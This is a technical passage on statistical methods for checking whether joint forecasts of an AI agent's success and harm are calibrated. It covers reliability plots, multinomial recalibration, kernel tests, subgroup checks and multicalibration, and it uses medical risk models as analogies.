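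Full calibration does not guarantee resolution, as forecaster A shows. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that a forecaster is fully calibrated if it reports the true outcome rates given some piece of information, however slight. A stricter standard would require correct probabilities for every combination of known facts about a run. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, call the medical equivalent utopian.

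### Why full calibration is hard to verify

Checking full calibration directly requires many runs with the same or nearly the same joint forecast. In whole percentages, a forecaster has 101 possible answers when stating a single probability, but 176,851 when stating four that sum to 100%. Rounding to the nearest ten points cuts this to 286, but it rounds almost every forecast of harmful success to zero.

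Gupta and Ramdas write that full calibration becomes infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five outcomes. They cite Vaicenavicius and colleagues, who are less pessimistic and write that data will typically run short when there are many outcomes, but that a complete plot is possible for up to four. In practice, the difficulty of checking full calibration depends on how many different forecasts a forecaster uses. It is easy to check for A and B, who each use only one, and hard for a language model that gives every task its own four probabilities.

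Some newer definitions of calibration error need less data because they give little weight to rare forecasts. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error*, multiply the error in each bin (a group of similar forecasts) by the bin's share of all runs before combining the bins. For most versions of their measure, the data needed to correct a forecaster then does not grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. However, this weighting can make a large error in forecasting harm look small. If 1% of runs have a 10% forecast of harmful success and a true rate of 30%, that bin contributes an error of only 0.2 percentage points, although these may be the runs an operator most needs to know about.

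Agent evaluators can therefore run only partial checks. It makes sense to start with the check that needs the least data and move on to more demanding ones only if there are enough harmful runs.

### Start with the counts

The check compares the number of times each outcome happened with its expected count, which is the sum of its forecast probabilities over all runs. If the forecasts are right and the runs are independent, the standard deviation of the count is the square root of the sum of q(1 − q) over all runs, where q is the outcome's forecast probability in each run. The table applies this check to forecaster B over 10,000 runs, using the counts that the true rates would give on average.

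| Outcome | Expected by B | Observed | Observed-to-expected ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful success | 100 | 180 | 1.80 | +8.0 |
| Harmless success | 4,900 | 4,820 | 0.98 | −1.6 |
| Harmful failure | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | −8.0 |
| Harmless failure | 4,900 | 4,980 | 1.02 | +1.6 |

All four gaps are 80 runs, but only the two for harmful outcomes are clearly larger than chance would explain. Repeated attempts at the same task are usually not independent, which makes the true standard deviations larger than the formula gives.

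### Draw a reliability plot for each outcome

A reliability plot shows whether the errors depend on the size of the forecast. The evaluator sorts the runs by the forecast probability of one outcome, divides them into bins, and plots the average forecast in each bin against the outcome's observed frequency in that bin. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. Each of the four outcomes needs its own plot.

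Bins of equal width work badly for harmful success because, with ten bins from 0% to 100%, every forecast below 10% falls into the first. Bins with equal numbers of runs, plotted on an axis that stops at the highest forecast, work better. In the running example, splitting 10,000 runs into five bins of 2,000 gives an average of about 36 harmful successes per bin.

Each point also needs a range showing how far it could move by chance. Vaicenavicius and colleagues compute this range by "consistency resampling". They draw a new set of forecasts at random from the real ones, draw an outcome for each forecast as if its probabilities were true, and recalculate the point. They repeat this 1,000 times and mark the 5th and 95th percentiles. For a bin of 2,000 runs with a 1.8% forecast, the range is about 26 to 46 harmful successes, or 1.3% to 2.3%. They also suggest plotting the gap between forecast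 and frequency instead of the frequency, because small deviations are then easier to see.

*Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) contains plots of this kind for 310 cases, with adaptive bins and smoothed curves. After recalibration, the curves were closer to the diagonal, particularly for the rarest class. A plot for harmful success needs far more data, because if 1.8% of runs were harmful successes, 310 runs would include only five or six of them.

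Van Calster and colleagues note that, with several outcomes, runs with the same forecast for one outcome can have different true frequencies depending on the other probabilities, as in the example of cancelling errors. A curve through the points therefore shows only an average relationship. To see more of the joint forecast, the evaluator can merge the two kinds of failure and plot the resulting three outcomes on a triangle. An arrow in each bin then runs from the average forecast to the observed frequencies. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes this kind of grouping as a way to inspect a forecast with many outcomes.

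### Fit a recalibration model

Plots show the errors, and a recalibration model summarises them in a few numbers. The usual model for several outcomes is multinomial logistic regression, which takes one outcome as the reference and models the odds of each of the others against it. With harmless failure as the reference, define

L11 = ln(q11 / q00), L10 = ln(q10 / q00), L01 = ln(q01 / q00).

If p11, p10, p01 and p00 are the true probabilities, the model is

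ln(p11 / p00) = a₁ + b₁·L11 + c₁·L10 + d₁·L01

ln(p10 / p00) = a₂ + b₂·L11 + c₂·L10 + d₂·L01

ln(p01 / p00) = a₃ + b₃·L11 + c₃·L10 + d₃·L01.

The evaluator fits the twelve numbers to the observed outcomes. For a calibrated forecaster, the intercepts a₁, a₂ and a₃ are 0, the matching slopes b₁, c₂ and d₃ are 1, and the other six slopes are 0. Before fitting, the evaluator must raise any forecast of exactly zero to a small positive floor, as with the log score.

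The simplest version fixes all nine slopes at these ideal values and fits only the three intercepts. A positive a₁ means that harmful success is more common, relative to harmless failure, than the forecasts imply. For B the intercepts are 0.57, −0.03 and −1.63. Since e^0.57 is about 1.77, the true odds of harmful success against harmless failure are about 1.77 times the odds B forecasts. Fitting the intercepts makes the expected counts equal the observed ones, so this version contains the same information as the table of counts. It also produces corrected forecasts, and B's corrected forecast is exactly A's.

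The matching slopes show whether forecasts vary too much or too little from run to run. If b₁ is 0.5 and the other two slopes in its equation are 0, a tenfold difference in the forecast odds corresponds to only about a threefold difference in the true odds, so the forecasts are too extreme. A slope above 1 means they are too cautious. The other six slopes show, for example, whether the odds of harmful success also depend on the forecast of harmless success in a way the forecaster missed.

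Van Calster and colleagues applied this method to a model for women whose early pregnancy did not show up on an ultrasound scan. The model predicts whether the pregnancy has failed, is developing normally in the womb, or is ectopic (outside the womb), which is the rarest and most dangerous outcome. Its developers had data on 197 women, only 12 of whom had ectopic pregnancies. On 1,422 later patients at the same hospital, the slope for ectopic against normal pregnancies was 0.71, and on 873 patients at another hospital it was 0.44. The intercepts were positive (0.60 and 0.86), so the model also understated the risk of ectopic pregnancy relative to normal pregnancy. Correcting the intercepts improved the Brier score at the second hospital from 0.286 to 0.278, and correcting the slopes as well improved it to 0.267. A forecaster that has learned about harm from a dozen incidents may well be miscalibrated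 in the same way.

A model with k outcomes has k − 1 intercepts and k(k − 1) parameters in all, so a model with four outcomes has 3 intercepts and 12 parameters. Van Calster and colleagues cite advice, based on yes-or-no outcomes, to have at least 100 to 200 cases in the smallest category when checking a model. In the running example, 10,000 runs include only about 20 harmful failures, so the evaluator should fit only the intercepts, and even then the intercept for harmful failure will be imprecise. The evaluator can also merge the two kinds of failure, which makes harmful success the smallest category, with about 180 cases, and reduces the full model to 6 parameters.

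The full model can't be estimated in two situations, however many runs there are. First, when a forecaster gives every run the same forecast, as A and B do, the forecasts don't vary, so they can't be used to estimate slopes. Second, for any product forecast, q11·q00 equals q10·q01, so L11 is always the sum of L10 and L01. L11 then adds no information to the other two, and many different sets of slopes fit the data equally well.

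Setting the six non-matching slopes to zero solves the problem for product forecasts that vary between runs. Martin and colleagues did this in their 2020 comparison of methods for joint risks. But Van Calster and colleagues warn that the result then depends on the choice of reference outcome. To see why, subtract the second equation from the first with the non-matching slopes at zero:

ln(p11 / p10) = (a₁ − a₂) + b₁·ln(q11 / q10) + (b₁ − c₂)·ln(q10 / q00).

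With harmless success as the reference, a non-matching slope reappears, and it is zero only if b₁ equals c₂. An evaluator who uses this shortcut should therefore choose the reference before seeing the results and report that choice.

### Why binned error figures can mislead

Many papers reduce a reliability plot to one number, the calibration error introduced earlier, which weights each bin's gap by its number of runs. This number can be too low or too high.

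Calibration error measured with bins is too low when a bin contains errors in both directions, because they cancel. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning can never increase the calibration error and may hide almost all of it. They tested a recalibrated image classifier on 25,000 images. With 15 bins, the measured error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

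With few runs per bin, the measured calibration error is usually too high, because a gap counts as an error whether chance pushed the observed frequency up or down. Suppose a forecaster correctly states 1.8% for harmful success and the evaluator uses bins of 100 runs. The average gap will still be about 1.1 percentage points, more than half the true rate. Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from weather forecasting that subtracts the expected effect of chance from each squared gap, much like the correction that Boeken and colleagues apply to repeated runs. The estimator corrects for chance but doesn't detect errors that cancel inside a bin.

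Because the two biases differ between forecasters, the forecaster with the lower binned error may not be better calibrated. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest consistency resampling to estimate how often a calibrated forecaster would get an error as large as the observed one. But Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, found that this test rejected calibrated forecasters too often. Each of their simulated data sets had 250 forecasts of ten outcomes, and false rejections became more common as the number of outcomes increased.

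### The kernel test

Widmann and colleagues avoid bins by comparing pairs of runs. For two runs i and j, they calculate

h(i, j) = K(i, j) × sum over the outcomes of (yᵢ − qᵢ)(yⱼ − qⱼ).

The weight K(i, j), called a kernel, is 1 when the two forecasts are identical and falls towards 0 as they become more different. The sum is positive when both forecasts were wrong in the same direction. If a forecaster is fully calibrated, the errors in separate runs are unrelated and h averages zero. If similar forecasts tend to be wrong in the same way, h averages above zero. With a suitable kernel, such as one that decays exponentially with distance, the expected value of h is zero only for a fully calibrated forecaster.

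The average of h over all pairs is an unbiased estimate of this value, so it does not make calibrated forecasters look worse when data are scarce. To test calibration, the evaluator simulates how large the average could be by chance if the forecaster were fully calibrated. In 10,000 simulated data sets for each of three forecasters, this test rejected the calibrated forecaster about as often as it should and was good at detecting the other two. A version with guarantees for any sample size was so conservative that it had little power.

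Passing the kernel test is reassuring only if the test could have detected an error that matters. In its basic form, the test treats an error of one percentage point as equally serious for every outcome, so noise from ordinary successes and failures obscures errors about harm. For B, the expected value of h is 0.000256, the same as the Brier gap between A and B. Over 1,000 runs, the estimate of h for a calibrated forecaster has a standard deviation of about 0.0007, nearly three times B's expected value. Counting harmful successes would detect B's error much more reliably, since B's expected shortfall over 1,000 runs is 2.5 standard deviations.

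The method allows different weights for different outcomes. For example, the evaluator can divide each outcome's term in the sum by a base rate fixed in advance. With B's base rates of 1% for each harmful outcome and 49% for each harmless one, B's expected value over 1,000 runs becomes more than five times the standard deviation. This weighted version is probably better for joint forecasts with rare harm, although Widmann and colleagues did not test it on rare outcomes.

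Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, also weight nearby forecasts more heavily, but they estimate the error in the units of a chosen score. For B, that error is the amount by which B is expected to do worse than A under the same score, because neither forecaster distinguishes between the runs.

### Evidence from medical forecasts

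Martin and colleagues' study comes closest to testing these checks on joint forecasts of two yes-or-no events. They simulated patients with two risk factors and two possible conditions, one affecting 29% of patients and the other 23%. They trained each method on 5,000 patients and tested its forecasts on 10,000 new ones, repeating this 100 times at each of five levels of dependence between the conditions. The table shows how often both conditions occurred, and how this compares with the rate when they were independent given the risk factors.

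| Correlation between the conditions | Both occurred | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5% | 1.0 times |
| 0.11 | 8.7% | 1.3 times |
| 0.23 | 11.0% | 1.7 times |
| 0.37 | 13.6% | 2.1 times |
| 0.50 | 16.1% | 2.5 times |

Two of the six methods multiplied separate forecasts for the two conditions. One used an ordinary model for each condition, and the other, stacked regression, let each model also use the other model's predictions. Both methods gave well-calibrated forecasts for each condition at every level of dependence, but they understated the chance of having both conditions, by more as the correlation rose. The methods ranked patients about equally well, so checking only the ranking would not have revealed the problem.

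The other four methods modelled the dependence:

- A classifier chain predicts one condition and then the other given the first, repeats this in the opposite order, and averages the results.
- Multinomial logistic regression treats the four combinations as four separate outcomes.
- A Bayesian probit model gives each patient two hidden scores with correlated random parts, and a condition occurs when its score is above zero.
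- Multivariate logistic regression adds a correlation term to the product of the two separate forecasts.

The first three stayed calibrated throughout. Multivariate logistic regression was miscalibrated when the dependence was strong, especially for patients with only the second condition. It applies one correlation to every patient, but each patient's marginal probabilities limit how large the correlation can be. Forecasts of an agent's success and harm could easily break this limit. If the model used the running example's correlation of 0.11 for a run with a 90% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of harm, it would put the probability of harmful success at 0.19%, more than the total chance of harm, and that of harmful failure below zero.

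The researchers also used records of 24,459 intensive-care admissions to predict whether a patient would stay at least five days and whether they would develop an acute kidney injury on the second or third day. Long stays occurred in 20.3% of admissions, kidney injuries in 16.1% and both in 4.46%. Multiplying the two overall rates gives 3.27%. The correlation between the two outcomes was only 0.08. But on the 30% of admissions held back for testing, the methods that multiplied separate forecasts clearly understated the joint risk, even after accounting for each patient's age, laboratory results and vital signs. All four methods that modelled the dependence between the outcomes were well calibrated.

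The same correlation matters more when one of the events is rare. At a correlation of 0.11, multiplying the two probabilities understated the joint rate by a factor of 1.3 in the simulation, but B understates harmful successes by a factor of 1.8. Martin and colleagues repeated the simulation with conditions that occurred in 6% and 5% of cases, and found similar results. But in all their tests, they trained the methods on thousands of cases from the same population as the test cases. A forecaster of agent harm will often have far fewer harmful runs to learn from, and the agent may change before the next batch of runs.

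## Checking the harm forecast at each level of predicted success

Operators tend to allow the runs that look likely to succeed, so the harm forecast needs to be right for those runs. A check over all runs cannot confirm this, because more harm than forecast at one level of predicted success can offset less harm than forecast at another. The evaluator should group the runs by predicted success, qS, and check whether harm occurs as often as forecast in each group.

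### Errors that cancel

Suppose a forecaster gives half of 10,000 runs a 20% chance of success and the other half an 80% chance. Both forecasts are calibrated, so 1,000 runs succeed in the low group and 4,000 in the high group. The forecaster gives every run a 2% chance of harm.

| Predicted success | Runs | Harmful runs expected | Harmful runs observed | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
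| 20% | 5,000 | 100 | 25 | −7.6 |
| 80% | 5,000 | 100 | 175 | +7.6 |
| *All runs* | 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The standard error of the count in each group is √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 9.9 runs. The harm forecast looks perfect overall, but it is four times the true rate in the low group and just over half the true rate in the high group.

These errors can reverse a decision. Suppose a success adds 1 unit of value and harm subtracts 30, whether or not the run succeeds. According to the forecasts, the average run gains 0.2 units in the high group and loses 0.4 in the low group, so the operator allows the high group and blocks the low one. At the true harm rates of 3.5% and 0.5%, the average run actually loses 0.25 units in the high group and would gain 0.05 in the low group. The operator expects to gain 1,000 units from the high group but loses 1,250.

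A forecaster that ranks cases well can still cause this kind of mistake. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of heart disease risk that ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual treatment threshold of 20% risk, the better calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the other overstated the risk and selected 206.

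### What full calibration implies

A forecaster whose four probabilities are fully calibrated will pass the check, apart from chance. To prove this, write q for the four probabilities together. Among runs with the same q, harmful successes occur with frequency q11 and harmful failures with frequency q01. Every harmful run is one or the other, so

P(harm | q) = q11 + q01 = qH.

Runs with the same q also have the same predicted success, because qS = q11 + q10. They therefore always fall into the same group. For any group G chosen by predicted success, averaging over the forecasts in it gives

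P(harm | qS in G) = average of qH over the runs in G.

The same proof holds for harmful success, with q11 in place of qH. It works for groups of any width, so if the harm rate in any group differs from its forecast by more than chance can explain, the joint forecast is not fully calibrated.

Calibrated marginals don't guarantee this, as the two-group example shows. Runs with success forecasts of 20% and 80% succeed 20% and 80% of the time, respectively. Every run has a 2% forecast of harm, and 2% of runs overall are harmful. Both marginals are calibrated, but the harm forecast is wrong in each group.

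*Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* uses a stricter definition that would rule this out. Under that definition, marginal forecasts are calibrated only if each event occurs as often as forecast among cases with the same forecasts for all the events. For an agent, harm would have to occur at rate qH among runs that share both qS and qH.

Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, study a similar property for competing forecasts of the same event. A forecaster is cross-calibrated if, whatever the other forecasters predict, the event occurs as often as that forecaster predicts. The success forecast predicts a different event from the harm forecast, but it can be treated the same way, as information that the harm forecast should already have used.

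A forecaster can also pass the check for harm without being fully calibrated. Forecaster B gives every run the same forecast and correctly predicts that 2% are harmful, so it passes even though it understates harmful successes, the runs that both succeed and cause harm. *Developing prediction models to estimate the risk of two survival outcomes* describes the same error in simulations of events that happen over time, and training the models on more patients did not remove it. The evaluator should therefore count harmful successes in each group as well as harmful runs.

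### Comparing the counts

The evaluator should choose the groups, and the size of error that matters, before seeing any outcomes. *Predicting Stroke Risk Based on Health Behaviours*, which presents a Canadian stroke model, did this for 67 subgroups of men and 65 of women. It counted an error as important if observed and predicted risk differed by more than 20% in relative terms, and applied this only to subgroups with more than 5% of all strokes. Under the same rule, the 20% threshold would apply to a group in the two-group example only if the group had more than 10 of the 200 harmful runs.

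For each group, the evaluator calculates the observed-to-expected ratios for harm and for harmful success. Brentnall and Cuzick (2020), in *Risk Models for Breast Cancer and Their Validation*, describe how to calculate an exact interval for such a ratio when the event is rare. They treat the expected count as fixed and the observed count as a draw from a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events.

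To apply this to harmful successes, suppose the forecaster multiplies the marginals and states a 0.4% chance of harmful success in the low group and 1.6% in the high group. Suppose also that success and harm are independent within each group, so 5 of the 25 harmful runs in the low group succeed, and 140 of the 175 in the high group.

| Outcome | Predicted success | Expected | Observed | Ratio (95% interval) |
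|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 20% | 100 | 25 | 0.25 (0.16 to 0.37) |
| Harm | 80% | 100 | 175 | 1.75 (1.50 to 2.03) |
| Harm | *All runs* | 200 | 200 | 1.00 (0.87 to 1.15) |
| Harmful success | 20% | 20 | 5 | 0.25 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Harmful success | 80% | 80 | 140 | 1.75 (1.47 to 2.07) |
| Harmful success | *All runs* | 100 | 145 | 1.45 (1.22 to 1.71) |

Multiplying the marginals is valid here, yet harmful successes are 45% more common than forecast. The error comes from the harm forecast, which does not account for how likely each run is to succeed. Forecaster B's error comes from the multiplication instead.

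The check works even if the success forecasts are overconfident, as agents' forecasts often are, because it uses them only to sort the runs. If an agent gives a new chance of success at every step, as in Hathidara's experiments, the evaluator should sort by the one given at the same time as the harm forecast. A later one may reflect events that happened after the harm forecast was made.

Repeated attempts at the same task make the Poisson intervals too narrow, but the evaluator can allow for this by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs. Similarly, in *SearchHorizonBench*, which tests agents that answer questions by searching, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) resampled 10,000 times by groups of questions that relied on the same source page.

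### The offset regression

Group counts ignore differences in predicted success inside a group. A logistic regression uses the exact forecasts and tests for a trend across all the runs. Write logit(p) for the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The model is

logit(probability of harm) = logit(qH) + a + b·qS.

The term logit(qH) is an offset, so the evaluator fixes its coefficient at 1 and estimates only a and b. If harm occurs as often as forecast at every level of predicted success, both estimates should differ from zero only by chance. A positive b means that harm becomes more common, relative to its forecast, as predicted success rises.

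In the two-group example, a is −2.06 and b is 3.29, with standard errors of 0.27 and 0.36. The groups differ by 0.6 in predicted success, so the ratio of actual to forecast odds of harm is about 7.2 times as high in the group with high predicted success as in the other group (exp(0.6 × 3.29) ≈ 7.2). A likelihood ratio test, which measures how much better the model fits the data with a and b free than with both at zero, gives a statistic of 129. If both were truly zero, the statistic would exceed 6.0 only 5% of the time.

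To measure overall bias, the evaluator leaves out b·qS and fits the intercept alone, because with b·qS included, the intercept a describes a hypothetical run with a 0% chance of success. The formula in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* gives a standard error of one divided by the square root of the sum of qH(1 − qH) over all runs, which is 1/14 here. The estimate is 0 ± 0.14 (two standard errors), so this simpler regression does not detect the problem.

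Medical researchers use the same method to test whether a model's predictors have kept their effects in new patients. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* quotes a study that kept the original model's prediction as the offset, added a new intercept and re-estimated the effect of each predictor. The original model was wrong about any predictor whose re-estimated effect differed from zero. The check on agents uses predicted success in place of the medical predictors.

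The regression can detect a difference that separate intervals leave uncertain. *Same Hospital, Different Outcome* (2026) reports on a model of deaths among stroke patients in northern Israel that did not use their population group. The model predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients, and 31 occurred. It predicted 15.6 among Arab patients, and 10 occurred. Predicted and actual deaths both totalled 41, as they must when researchers check a model of this kind on the patients they fitted it to. The ratios of actual to predicted deaths were 1.22 and 0.64, and both 95% intervals included 1. But a regression that compared the two groups directly found a difference in calibration that was only just significant (p = 0.048).

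A straight-line term can also miss an error. Suppose the harm forecast is 2% for every run, and equal numbers of runs have predicted success of 20%, 50% and 80%. If the true harm rates in these three groups are 1%, 4% and 1%, the regression gives zero for both a and b, although harm in the middle group is twice as common as forecast. The group counts would reveal this, so the evaluator needs both methods.

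In their 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a popular alternative that combines the gaps in all the groups into a single P value. The test has low power, and its P value does not indicate the type or size of the error. Brentnall and Cuzick add that with enough data the test will reject any model, because no model is exactly right. Reporting the ratio and interval for each group avoids most of these problems.

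### Choosing and testing the groups

Grouping several levels of predicted success together can hide errors in the harm forecasts. The previous section described a forecaster who used four joint forecasts equally often and whose errors cancelled in every separate check. The success forecasts were 32%, 36%, 62% and 66%. The corresponding harm forecasts were 3%, 7%, 3% and 7%, and the true harm rates were 4%, 6%, 2% and 8%. If the evaluator puts the two lower levels of predicted success in one group and the two higher levels in another, harm is 5% in each group, as forecast. If each level has its own group, the harm forecast is off by one percentage point in all four.

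Narrow groups have too few harmful runs for a reliable check, particularly if the evaluator also sorts by the harm forecast. Strähl and Ziegel demonstrate this problem with an earlier test by Feinberg and Stewart, which sorts cases by two forecasts. Five intervals for each forecast give 25 combinations, and a forecaster passes only if the observed frequency falls inside the stated interval in every combination that occurs. In simulations, a forecaster who always stated the correct interval passed 11% of the time with 10,000 cases and 85% of the time with a million. Some combinations were so rare that a few chance outcomes were enough to make the forecaster fail.

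Group boundaries should include any threshold that the operator uses. If the operator allows runs with predicted success above 70%, a group from 60% to 80% would mix allowed runs with blocked ones. It makes sense to set the remaining boundaries so that each group has a similar expected number of harmful runs, rather than a similar total number of runs.

Testing several groups raises the chance of a false alarm. Five groups with two counts each give ten comparisons. If these were independent and each had a 5% false alarm rate, a perfect forecaster would have a 40% chance of failing at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so a gap has to exceed about 2.8 standard errors, instead of 2.0, to count as a failure. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* used this correction to compare calibration across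 race, gender, hospital and type of insurer.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary here, because every harmful success is also a harmful run and the two counts tend to move together. Strähl and Ziegel adjust for several tests by simulation instead, and the evaluator can adapt their method to joint forecasts:

- Draw one of the four outcomes for each run, using its stated probabilities.
- Record the largest gap, in standard errors, across all groups and both counts.
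- Repeat this several thousand times, and reject the forecasts if the real largest gap exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

Simulation also works better for small counts, where standard errors are unreliable. If a group has 0.8 expected harmful successes and 3 occur, the ratio is 3.75, but 3 or more would occur 5% of the time even if the forecast were right. If 2 are expected and none occur, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0 to 1.84, so the true rate could be almost twice the forecast. The evaluator should decide in advance to merge groups with such small expected counts with their neighbours.

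Sparse groups also cause trouble in a regression that gives each group its own coefficient, because the estimate for a group with no harmful runs is minus infinity. Strähl and Ziegel had the same problem, called separation, and used Firth's method, which adds a small penalty so that the estimates are always finite.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

| Question | Answer in the two-group example | Forecast to compare it with |
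|---|---|---|
| How common is harm, given predicted success? | 0.5% at 20% and 3.5% at 80% | qH |
| How common is harm, given actual success? | 2.9% (145 of 5,000 successes) | q11 / qS |
| How high was predicted success, given harm? | 80% in 175 of the 200 harmful runs | None |

This section covers how to check the harm forecast at each level of predicted success. An operator can act on the result before a run, because the forecast is available then.

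How often harm occurs when the agent actually succeeds matters when the operator reviews finished work. As explained earlier, comparing this rate with qH would penalise an honest forecaster, so the evaluator should compare it with the conditional harm forecast. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, illustrate this kind of unfairness with rain forecasts for two cities. The forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance on each of ten days in the other. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that the forecasts for its sunny days were much gloomier than those for the other city's sunny days. But nobody could have known beforehand which days would be sunny, and the forecasts for both cities matched how often it rained.

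An incident review that looks up the forecasts for harmful runs finds the distribution of predicted success given harm. In the example, 87.5% of harmful runs had high predicted success, but this alone doesn't show that such runs are more likely to cause harm. Suppose 9,000 runs have predicted success of 80%, 1,000 have 20%, and harm occurs in exactly 2% of each group, as forecast. Then 180 of the 200 harmful runs, or 90%, had high predicted success, because most runs did.

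### Multicalibration

The harm forecast might also be wrong for groups of runs defined by something other than predicted success, such as runs with access to customer records or runs of a new version of the agent. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration to protect groups of people from discriminatory predictions. It requires a forecast to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, but membership must be identifiable from information available in advance.

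Forecasts would have to be perfect to be correct for every conceivable subgroup, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require correctness only for groups that a simple rule can identify. The check in this section is whether the harm forecast is multicalibrated for groups that depend on predicted success.

The formal definition includes a tolerance α. In each group, for all but a share α of its members, the true average probability among those with the same forecast must be within α of that forecast. When harm is rare, α has to be very small. A tolerance of 2 percentage points would accept the harm forecasts in the two-group example, even though both are off by 1.5 points. But Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' upper bound on the number of cases needed to learn a multicalibrated forecast grows with 1/α^5.5, so making the tolerance ten times smaller raises the bound by a factor of about 300,000, though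 the number actually needed may be far lower.

Newer definitions replace groups with weights. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) allows the weight of each case to depend on both its circumstances and its forecast. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) measures the error by multiplying each gap between forecast and outcome by a weight, averaging over all cases with the same forecast v, and adding up the sizes of these averages:

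error = sum over v of |average of weight × (v − outcome), counting only cases with forecast v|.

The average covers all runs, counting those with other forecasts as zero, and the final figure uses the weights that make the error largest. In the example, a weight of 1 for the high group and 0 for the low group gives an error of 0.75 points, because the high group is off by 1.5 points and makes up half the runs. If it made up only 1% of runs, the same mistake would add 0.015 points. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead measure each error relative to the size of its group, so a forecaster cannot hide errors by spreading them over many small groups. This makes their version safer for an operator worried about rare but dangerous runs.

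Other work from 2026 addresses problems that also arise with agents:

- *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) covers linked predictions, where one quantity has meaning only relative to another, such as the average length of a hospital stay and the spread around that average. Success and harm given success have a similar structure.
- *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) estimates the error from imperfect labels, which could help when a language model judges the runs. In simulations where the labelling process was known, the estimation error shrank with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many.
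- *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) notes that multicalibrated forecasts can sometimes adapt to a new population without retraining, but that the limits of this guarantee need more study.

These methods come from general statistics and machine learning, so how well they would work on joint forecasts for agents is unknown.

### Repairing a failed check

The simplest correction is to replace the forecasts in each group with the observed rates. To keep the joint forecast consistent, the evaluator should correct the probabilities of harmful success and harmful failure, then subtract them from the forecast probabilities of success and failure, respectively, to get the probabilities of the harmless outcomes. The table lists harmful success, harmless success, harmful failure and harmless failure, in that order.

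| Predicted success | Original forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4%, 19.6%, 1.6%, 78.4% | 0.1%, 19.9%, 0.4%, 79.6% |
| 80% | 1.6%, 78.4%, 0.4%, 19.6% | 2.8%, 77.2%, 0.7%, 19.3% |

Predicted success was already right, so it stays at 20% and 80%. The evaluator gets the same numbers by taking the multinomial model that Van Calster and colleagues applied to early pregnancies and fitting its intercepts separately in each group. When forecasts vary within groups, the evaluator can correct the harm forecast more smoothly by adding a + b·qS from the offset regression to logit(qH), but must then adjust q11 separately.

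When groups overlap, correcting the forecasts for one group can make them worse for another. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues solve this with an algorithm that looks for a group, and a forecast level within it, where the average forecast is off by more than the tolerance. It shifts those forecasts by the size of the gap, then searches again until no such group remains. The process must end because every shift brings the forecasts closer to the true probabilities. If a share γ of all runs has an average gap of Δ, shifting their forecasts by Δ reduces the mean squared distance from the true probabilities by γΔ². That distance starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so if every shift involves at least a share γ of the runs and a gap of at least α, there can be at most 1/(γα²) shifts. Multicalibration therefore sacrifices almost no accuracy, unlike many other fairness requirements.

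This argument assumes that the evaluator knows the true gaps. In practice the evaluator estimates them from a limited number of runs, so the repair also adjusts the forecasts for chance variation. Suppose a group of 500 runs has a correct harm forecast of 2%, but 16 runs turn out harmful instead of the expected 10. A count at least this high happens by chance about 5% of the time. Raising the forecast to 3.2% makes the expected count match the observed one on those 500 runs, but the forecaster will then expect 16 harmful runs in the next 500 and see about 10. Repeating the check on the old data cannot expose this error, because the repair forces the counts to match there.

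Repeated corrections make the problem worse because each one depends on the results of the last. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that the usual guarantees about sampling error assume the analyst chose the questions in advance. Their algorithm uses the data to choose which group to examine next, so it would need a new sample after every correction. They avoid this with techniques from differential privacy, which add noise to the answers so that the algorithm cannot adapt too closely to one sample.

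An evaluator making a single correction can divide the tasks in two, fit the correction on one half, freeze it and repeat the check on the other half. All attempts at the same task should go into the same half. Ning and colleagues tested success forecasts for search agents this way, fitting a correction on 120 questions and applying it unchanged to 1,632 new ones. On the new questions, the raw forecasts had an average squared penalty of 0.237, worse than the 0.215 from always forecasting the earlier success rates. The corrected forecasts scored 0.180.

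The correction also removed large errors from the forecasts of how much a further search would improve the agent's chance of a correct answer. But this improvement varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, and the corrected forecasts predicted it only about as well as using the average improvement for every question. Ning and colleagues did not study harm, but their result suggests that better success forecasts may not also repair the harm forecast.

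## How many runs a calibration check needs when harmful successes are rare

An evaluator who sorts runs into groups can have too few harmful successes even with thousands of runs. The task in the running example produces about 180 harmful successes in 10,000 runs, with a standard deviation of 13, or 7% of the count. If only 0.1% of runs were harmful successes, the evaluator would see about 10, with a standard deviation of 3.2, or 32% of the count.

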